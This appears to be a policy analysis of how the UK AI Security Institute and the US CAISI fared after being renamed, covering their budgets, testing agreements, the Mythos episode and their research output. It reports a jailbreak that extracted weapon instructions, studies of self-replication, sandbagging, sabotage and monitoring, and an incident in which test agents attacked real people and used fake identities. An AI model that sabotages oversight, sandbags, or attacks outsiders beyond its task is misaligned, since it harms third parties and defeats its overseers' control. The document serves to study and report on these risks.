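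The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. That is high for the British civil service, but many of the institute's researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty". People who think of a job that way may not stay long, so the institute has to keep recruiting.

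Salaries account for only part of the AI Security Institute's costs. If all 100 employees earned the maximum salary, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The institute also puts more than £15 million into research grants, and it needs computing power to test large models. A budget cut could therefore reduce grants or testing while leaving the headcount unchanged.

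The leadership changed in London too, but with less disruption. Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, took over in 2025 and was interim director in May 2026. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Other senior people stayed. Ian Hogarth was still the institute's chair in May 2026. He had helped found it and sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an adviser to the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak created the institute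 when he was prime minister, and it has since worked under Starmer and Burnham.

### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. Access before release is the most valuable part, because the company can still strengthen a model's safeguards or delay its launch.

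Both arrangements continued after the renaming. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described recent joint testing with the center under its new name. In May 2026 the center reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give its staff access to the companies' models for evaluation. This raised the number of developers that have signed with the American body since 2024 from two to five.

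All five agreements are voluntary, and so are Trump's later measures. Stanciuc reported that an executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests. In September 2026, Trump asked companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

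Government agencies can also get access to a model without going through the center. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, even though Hegseth had labelled the company a risk. So Anthropic's dispute with one department did not shut it out of the whole government. But an intelligence agency that uses a model for its own purposes is not evaluating it, which is the center's job.

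### British access

The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. These cover more than testing, but Beaumont wrote that each includes a commitment to work with the institute. In late 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. It also has a partnership with Microsoft. A research partnership can give scientists information they would not get by testing a finished product, but it does not by itself guarantee access to every new model before release.

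The New York Times watched the institute use its access to models in May 2026. Four specialists asked a chatbot for help making an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

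Anthropic's Mythos model is the best evidence that Britain's access still mattered after the renaming. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the company feared it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. Only about 40 organisations could use it at first, according to Mitchell. The New York Times reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

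Anthropic could have refused, and the institute receives no information about how companies train their leading models. Its staff can discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but without that information it is harder for them to work out why, or to tell whether the company's fix has removed the problem or only hidden it from the test.

Because the institute depends on companies' consent, it also finds it harder to take a side in politics. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies might share less with the institute if they expect it to become their regulator. But a regulator could require companies to provide what the institute now has to request.

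### Survival and capacity

To do its job, an institute needs enough skilled people, computing power and time to test the models that companies offer. It may lack these even if it survives with its agreements intact.

The British institute kept most of its capacity. It tested Mythos and published results within six days, which required specialists and tools already in place. But it could gradually fall behind, because its planned budget is flat until 2030 while companies keep releasing more capable models that take more work to test. For example, testing whether an agent can carry out a long cyberattack requires a realistic network for it to attack. The institute has used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

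The American center lacked capacity even before its directors began to leave. Its three new agreements in 2026 increased the number of models it could test, but its budget for the year stayed at about $10 million. ABC News reported that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, although the center's job includes finding faults in OpenAI's products.

NIST's request to Congress for an extra $16 million gives a rough measure of the shortage. The agency expected to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the money and four without it. By 2029, it expected to publish 12 a year with the money and five without it.

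The request would also create 34 posts, including AI evaluators, research engineers and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. The highest salary listed is $169,279, about $25,000 below the British institute's top salary for staff outside its senior leadership. Even with the money, the center would have to compete for recruits with American AI companies, which pay far more. NIST assumed that hiring would take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year.

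## Was it the security framing that protected them?

The security framing can explain part of the American center's survival, but the center's defenders also made arguments that had little to do with security when the government threatened to dismiss most of its staff. The framing can explain almost none of the British institute's survival, because the institute was not facing closure when Kyle renamed it.

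Each explanation for their survival leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Security framing | Officials give security as their reason for keeping the body, and they also spare other programmes with a security purpose |
| Developers wanted one federal contact | Companies ask for such an office, its new tasks resemble their request, and testing stays voluntary |
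| Support in Congress from both parties | The support is older than the security language, and money continues whatever the name |
| Competition with China | The body gets work on Chinese models, and officials resist anything that might slow American companies |
| Britain never meant to close its institute | Ministers have plans for the institute before they rename it |

### What its defenders told Lutnick

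In February, Fortune (2025) judged the American institute "effectively done for", because the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. In the first round, NIST had dismissed only 73 probationary employees by 10 March, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

On that day, eight organisations wrote to Howard Lutnick to defend NIST's work on AI. Most represented technology companies, but Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, which campaign for AI safety, also signed. i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), as the letter is titled, recognised "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". Lutnick renamed the institute three months later, so the timing fits the theory that security language saved it.

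But the signatories wrote far more about American leadership than about security. They reminded Lutnick that NIST's AI work had begun under Trump's first administration, praised its "light-touch, non-regulatory approach", and warned that downsizing NIST would hurt American companies. They did not name the AI Safety Institute, though Americans for Responsible Innovation had named it a week earlier in a separate letter to Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. If these letters influenced Lutnick, any of their arguments could have been the reason.

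In June 2025 Lutnick described national security both as a reason for testing and as an excuse for regulation, so his explanation doesn't settle whether the security framing protected them. A month later, Paulo Carvao saw the renaming as a shift from managing long-term risk to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness" (Carvao (2025)).

### The companies' front door

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies could choose whether to work with the office, which would compare American AI with rivals', check foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and coordinate standards for protecting frontier models from national security risks.

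Lutnick gave the renamed center nearly the same tasks, including the role of industry's main contact in government. This explanation has the closest match between what someone asked for and what Lutnick did.

The match does not prove that Lutnick was following OpenAI's proposal, since others were giving similar advice. TechTarget reported that Hodan Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, wanted the government to preserve the institute but refocus it on standards, so that businesses could adopt AI more smoothly.

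OpenAI also used security arguments. Lehane warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the developer DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and proposed that the government share classified intelligence on threats with American companies. But OpenAI also asked for protection from state rules on frontier models, having counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. In 2026, when the politics had changed, OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* still called for Washington to lead testing within a single national regime.

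Businesses have also defended NIST's work without relying on security. In February 2026, technology, banking, car and cable groups asked Lutnick not to change the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). Companies had spent time and money adapting to it, and lobbyists feared officials would remove parts of it as "woke". The Action Plan had called for such changes seven months earlier, yet companies were still using the framework. A government product can apparently last for a while because businesses depend on it.

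### Congress and competition with China

Support in Congress began while the institute still had "safety" in its name. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican senator Todd Young sponsored a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, and senators from both parties joined them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes a letter in which more than 45 technology organisations supported the bill, arguing that without the institute, the United States risked "ceding leadership to other countries". The renaming did not change Congress's cap on the body's funding, which also suggests that the new language made little difference in Congress.

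In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law. According to Roll Call, the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, putting "security" in the American center's name for the first time. The Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a ceiling set by House appropriators.

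In a letter that month, the Republican senator Ted Budd also defended the center, arguing that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" (Budd (2026)). He sent copies to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security secretary, among others, so he evidently expected security officials to be interested even though he argued from competitiveness.

MacKenzie reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had credited the center's survival in 2025 to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carson had lobbied for the institute and had reason to flatter its supporters, but he still did not credit security language alone. Support from Congress explains the center's steady funding better than the turnover in its leadership, since no law prevented the White House from removing Collin Burns as director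 after four days.

Competition with China explains why the center tests Chinese models, including DeepSeek, whose published evaluation Budd cited. It explains less well why the center also tested unreleased American models. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Rivalry with China also gave opponents of oversight an argument, because they feared that regulation would slow American companies. A government that wanted to test Chinese models but shared that fear might keep a testing body but leave it small and voluntary, as this one did.

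### The same language in London

The British and American governments both adopted security language in 2025, so that language cannot explain why the British institute ended up with far more money and steadier leadership. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American center, even after including a government loan that raises the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

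Ministers already intended to put the British institute on a statutory footing before the renaming, so the government was unlikely to have been planning to close it. The new name may still have helped the institute in the Spending Review four months later.

### Security programmes that suffered anyway

A security purpose was not enough to protect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which secures government networks and helps defend services such as power and water. The Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House then proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget.

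The administration's complaint about CISA was political. In its May 2025 budget request, the White House accused the agency of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems. Many Republicans saw CISA's earlier work against election disinformation as interference with free speech.

The Pentagon's research on climate change was also cancelled. In March 2025 the Defense Department cut 91 social science studies, including work on climate change and global migration, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. It had paid for such research partly to anticipate instability abroad. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap".

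In both cases, the administration associated a security programme with a cause it disliked. Critics likewise linked the AI Safety Institute with work on bias and fairness. NIST had dropped "AI fairness" from its partners' agreement before Lutnick announced the center's security tasks. Dropping subjects the administration disliked may therefore have protected the institute more than adding security work did.

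Two programmes are a small sample, and CISA is far larger than the center, so officials looking for savings or for opponents had more to find there. Still, both cases are evidence against the idea that a security purpose reliably protects a programme from this administration.

### Mythos gets Washington's attention

Senior officials took more interest in testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

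Mythos did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Sarkariforms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Vice President Vance held a call with the leaders of the main AI companies that month. He told them that such models threatened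 small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to cope. Fourteen months earlier in Paris, Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

The date of Vance's alarm could show whether officials were already concerned before Mythos. Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent spoke to company leaders a week before the announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts Vance's call after Mythos had shown what it could do. The reports may describe two different calls. Even a call before the announcement could have been a response to Mythos if Anthropic had briefed the government privately.

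On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Another said that every department except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles had been receptive to Bessent's fears for the financial system.

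In early May the center announced its three new testing agreements. It had also renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that new models might have to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

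That went too far for others in the administration. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but withdrew it at the last minute after executives and advisers objected. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow pace and had clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over who should do what.

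Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The Brennan Center reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after that change. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the depleted CISA to develop classified tests of hacking ability. It gave the Commerce Department, which houses the center, only a consultative role.

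### Twenty days offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the much more forceful step of imposing export controls on Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos for the general public. Amazon had told the administration about a way to bypass the safeguards on both models. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who worked for Anthropic, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

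Cybersecurity experts objected in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but the center and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and the company had to make further changes. The models returned on 1 July. This account comes from a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and the official had an interest in making the process look careful.

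If the account is right, the center's technical judgement helped keep two commercial models offline, although the center has no legal power to block a release. In Transformer's account, the center played a smaller role. It seems to have tested a model days before the shutdown, but its findings had little influence on the decision, and Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Both accounts can be true if the center's specialists examined the repairs while politicians decided when to impose and lift the ban.

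In any case, the center was closer to senior officials than before. Around April, the month of the Mythos announcement, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it, according to a report cited by Reuters. But senior officials who took an interest in AI testing did not always listen to the testers.

### The event or the framing?

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of position to Mythos. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that officials had sneered at safety concerns a year before. The best evidence for this view is that the same security argument had achieved little without Mythos. In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, made a detailed national security case for making the center the government's lead agency on AI risks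 and funding it properly. Two months later, Congress left the center's maximum funding unchanged.

Officials also became more willing to use the word "safety" once they were worried. The White House described its April meeting with Amodei as partly about "ensuring safety", and Hassett spoke of proving models safe. If officials had accepted only a security framing, they would probably have avoided the word. In September, Trump asked companies to police themselves after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, according to ABC News. He asked only for voluntary action, but he was responding to a risk that doesn't require a hostile user.

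Some evidence points the other way. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a White House plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. One source said that officials had begun work on the plan before Mythos. If so, some of them already accepted the security case for testing. But this account comes from a single anonymous source, and the plan assigned the testing to the Pentagon, not the center.

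The framing may have helped indirectly. Because the center survived 2025, the government had experienced testers and agreements with two leading developers when Mythos arrived. If security language helped keep the center open, it was partly responsible for that readiness. Mythos also fit the framing well, since officials already regarded hacking as a security problem. Their response to it therefore doesn't show how they would have reacted to an equally alarming model whose main danger was misalignment.

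In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams doubt that Mythos changed the administration's approach much. They note that the June order was voluntary and that most major developers had already agreed to testing. They think the shorter review period was a compromise with officials who feared that regulation would weaken America's lead over China. The export controls are hard to reconcile with a purely hands-off policy, but they were an emergency measure against one company rather than a general system of oversight.

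### Does security language persuade conservatives?

Experiments on climate policy give advocates little reason for confidence in security framing. In December 2010, Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans to read a news article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security, then measured their emotional reactions. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), they reported that the health article did most to produce emotions consistent with support for action. The security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. The researchers grouped people by their attitudes to climate change, not by party.

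In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy across ideological and partisan groups* (2017), Singh and Swanson compared how people in different parties responded to arguments about national security, human rights and the environment. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, but some of the arguments made Republicans and people on the right consider it less important.

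Climate change was already a partisan subject when these researchers ran their experiments, and frontier AI may be less so. Lutnick, as Commerce secretary, was also not a typical survey respondent. He heard from companies, senators and advocates, and could have adopted security language because it suited a decision he had made for other reasons. The experiments still undermine the assumption that conservatives will support almost anything described as security.

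### How much can the framing explain?

In Washington, the security framing probably helped by giving officials an acceptable reason to keep testing American models. CISA's losses show that the framing was not sufficient, and there is no good evidence that it was necessary. The companies' wish for a voluntary federal contact explains the center's new role at least as well as the framing does, and support in Congress explains the center's steady funding better. Mythos explains most of the attention that testing received after April 2026.

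The Commerce Department's papers from February to June 2025 could change this judgement. The most useful would be any plan to close the institute, officials' reasons for dropping that plan, and the lists NIST used to decide whom to dismiss. If Lutnick abandoned a closure plan after a briefing on cyberattacks or biological weapons, the security argument deserves much more credit. If he had already decided to keep the institute because companies wanted it, security was mainly a way to present the decision. Dated drafts of the White House's testing plan would show how far the plan had got before officials learned of Mythos. The British institute's funding bid in the 2025 Spending Review, and the Treasury's comments on it, would show whether the new name helped it get money.

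## Which research continued and which was dropped?

Misalignment makes up a much larger share of the British institute's published work than it did before February 2025, even though critics of the renamings had feared that a security mandate would squeeze out research on misalignment and domestic harms. The critics were nearly right about misalignment in the United States until October 2026, when the center helped write guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to. Neither body lists any research on discrimination from after its renaming, though the British institute still studies several other domestic harms.

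### A count of British publications

The British institute (AISI) publicly lists 25 blog posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from March 2025 to October 2026. Many summarise papers or tests, and others announce grants, software or partnerships. The table gives each post's main subject, based on its title and summary.

| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
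|---|---|---|
| Models' own behaviour and ways to control it | 1 | 19 |
| Hacking, biology and chemistry | 2 | 11 |
| Influence on people and effects on society | 2 | 8 |
| Fraud, child abuse material and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| General methods, safeguards and announcements | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The first row covers models that evade control, cheat, hide their abilities or act against instructions, and research on preventing this. Before the renaming, the only post mainly on these subjects was an August 2024 plan for "safety cases", structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Afterwards, 26 per cent of posts were mainly on these subjects. A more generous count would add two other early posts on safety cases and one on automating AI research, raising the earlier share to only 16 per cent.

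Some of the later posts describe work that must have begun under the old name. If the new mandate had been displacing research on misalignment, that research's share of posts should have fallen as the older projects finished. It stayed about the same, at 8 of 31 posts in the rest of 2025 and 11 of 41 in the first ten months of 2026.

Counting posts is a crude method because a grant announcement counts as much as a study with tens of thousands of participants, and the number of posts on a subject is a poor guide to how many staff worked on it. The count also leaves out secret work. In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* said that some of the institute's methods and objectives were too sensitive to publish, and it gave no details of the institute's work on science with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Research on weapons and hacking is more likely to be secret than research on misalignment,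 so misalignment probably makes up a smaller share of the institute's effort than of its publications.

The increase may also be unrelated to the renaming. Models became much better at acting on their own between 2024 and 2026, which gave the institute more to study whatever its name. But the count rules out the claim that the new name ended this research.

### Can models copy themselves or hide their abilities?

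The institute's criteria for choosing subjects allowed research on misalignment. According to its research agenda, it considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, so researchers could justify a project on either ground. The agenda listed six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team would test whether models could evade the measures meant to control them, and how likely they were to try.

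AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 as the institute's first public summary of two years of testing, devoted a chapter to loss of control. One of the chapter's two subjects was self-replication. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), pay for computing power, install the copy and keep it running. The institute's RepliBench benchmark tests models on simplified versions of these steps, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

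The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on the 11 tasks that the institute tracked. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing, so the institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside a test.

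The chapter's other subject was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A security body has its own reason to study this, because it can't rely on its misuse tests if a model can sandbag on questions about biological weapons.

The institute found that models can sandbag when told to. To find out whether they also do it unprompted, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. The monitor found no model stating in its written reasoning that it intended to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor could have missed a model that kept such an intention out of its written reasoning, which weakens the evidence that models don't sandbag unprompted.

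Sandbagging also gets harder to detect as models improve. With small models, the institute had good results from probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning became less accurate as tasks got harder. When the institute tested a larger model on a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy, perhaps because honest mistakes on difficult tasks closely resemble deliberate ones. The institute has since published a comparison of ten detection methods.

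### Tests of what models are inclined to do

RepliBench measures whether a model can copy itself, but not whether it would try to. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute reported tests of whether three Anthropic models would sabotage the development of future AI systems. In simulations, the models worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to commit sabotage, for example by weakening safety measures or adding subtle bugs to the tools meant to oversee AI.

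In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for newer models, including a comparison of their private reasoning with their messages to users. In some runs, the institute gave a model a history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Anthropic models. The institute could not explain the difference. It also warned that models may recognise a test and behave better as a result.

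These are tests of misalignment in the strict sense, since the simulated assistant has no malicious user. The institute also funds such research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. Some of that money comes from partners, so the total doesn't measure the government's own commitment. Still, the institute would be unlikely to have recruited other funders for misalignment research if it were quietly abandoning the subject.

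### The cyber test that went wrong

A routine hacking test gave AISI its most serious evidence of misalignment. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which agents running on seven models had to solve a security challenge. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet without being told to.

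The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

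Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In some runs they had also misconfigured the instructions, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond its task. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where a legitimate solution was available. The institute did not know whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

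The incident partly supports those who worry about a security mindset. The institute was measuring what a malicious person could do with these models, and its safeguards fitted that purpose. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring caught the problem by flagging unusual traffic. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. So although the institute had a large programme on misalignment, it had not applied enough of what it knew to its own hacking tests.

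As well as tightening security, AISI (2026) investigated failures of alignment, which it treated as a separate contributing cause. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. They therefore advised testers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation merely because the model appears to think nothing is real.

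The institute now looks for this behaviour in new models. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The American center's publications

NIST's page of updates lists 16 items from the center since Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

| Main subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 5 |
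| Methods of measurement and evaluation, including the draft on uplift | 5 |
| Agents that act without instructions | 1 |
| Other items, mostly agreements with outside bodies | 5 |

Only one item in 16 is therefore mainly about a model's own behaviour. The center also published a little elsewhere on the subject. In December 2025 it described how models can cheat in tests of agents, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Such cheating is a mild form of misalignment, because the model pursues a score in a way its testers did not intend, but evaluators have to prevent it anyway to get accurate results.

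These numbers are too small for precise comparisons with Britain. The center had also completed far more evaluations than it published, and some of the unpublished ones may have dealt with misalignment. ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November.

The center's stated priorities are consistent with the count. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A researcher could study misalignment under "secure deployment", but none of the five priorities requires that work.

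The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST a basis for working on AI failures that involve no attacker. The plan called for resilience, with an instruction to prepare for AI systems that fail so that critical services suffer as little as possible, and such preparation has to cover failures without an attacker. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted this instruction in *AI Incident Management*, presented at a May 2026 workshop that drew more than 400 people. Cihon worked at the center and Raunak in another part of NIST. NIST's account of the event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), included harms from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions".

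The center went further on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance is about "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so a hacker tricking an agent into stealing data is not primarily a control incident.

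Two agencies that normally deal with spies and hackers helped write guidance on control incidents, which by definition have no attacker. They distinguished these incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. An agent may cause both at once by breaking into another company's network, but it may also make unauthorised payments or move machinery without hacking anything.

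The guidance is voluntary and covers training and evaluation, before the public has access to a model. The three agencies advise companies to restrict agents' access to networks and to each other, and to watch for ways a model could copy its own weights. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and build ways to stop them quickly. The agencies also recommend notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

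This research and advice is about control, however, which is only part of the problem. The guidance's ten practices concern preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents. None concerns how to train a model to respect its limits in the first place. The British institute works on both alignment and control, and lists them as separate research areas.

The center's next major document, the draft on measuring uplift, returned to people's use of AI. NIST opened it for comment until 22 February 2027. British researchers have measured uplift by asking people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. Such an experiment can detect a serious danger even if the model is perfectly obedient, but it doesn't test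 whether the model has aims of its own.

### Domestic harms that survived in Britain

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in February 2025 that Britain's narrower approach could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. Readers can check this concern against the department's 2023 plan for testing harm to society, which listed the subjects the AI Safety Institute was supposed to cover.

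| Subject in the 2023 plan | Published work since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Surveys and trials on emotional dependence |
| Manipulation | A persuasion study with over 76,000 participants |
| Damage to trust in institutions | A study of chatbots and voters covers part of this |
| Privacy | An international test that included leaks of sensitive information |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | None listed |

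Birtwistle was right about discrimination, and the institute seems to have done little work on privacy. But it did far more work on psychological effects and manipulation than his warning implied.

The persuasion study was the institute's first paper in the journal *Science*, according to Beaumont. Researchers measured people's views on political issues before and after conversations with a model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade had a greater effect than increasing its size. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Kyle's press release had left persuasion and disinformation off its list of risks, but the institute published the study ten months later.

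A related study surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of chatbots in politics. In the week before the 2024 general election, 32 per cent of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI, equivalent to about 13 per cent of everyone eligible to vote. The institute then ran experiments comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and found that both improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. It noted that other researchers had found otherwise.

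The institute also studies emotional dependence on chatbots. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The institute also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the hourly average, and many users described anxiety, depression or restlessness. People who post in such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most, so their reactions are weak evidence about ordinary users. In 2026 the institute published further studies on models that flatter users and on whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked.

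Research on other domestic harms continued under the heading of crime. For its early tests of criminal misuse, the institute wrote questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to several models, and had another model grade whether the answers gave substantial help. These tests measured only whether a model would comply with a single written request. The institute later developed a way to test how much AI could help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. In December 2025 it described its work with the government and specialists to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

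Calling these subjects crimes made them easier to fit into a security mandate, but it also limited what researchers could ask about them. Fraud research covers how a criminal might use a model to cheat a bank's customers, but not whether the bank's own model wrongly denies some of them loans.

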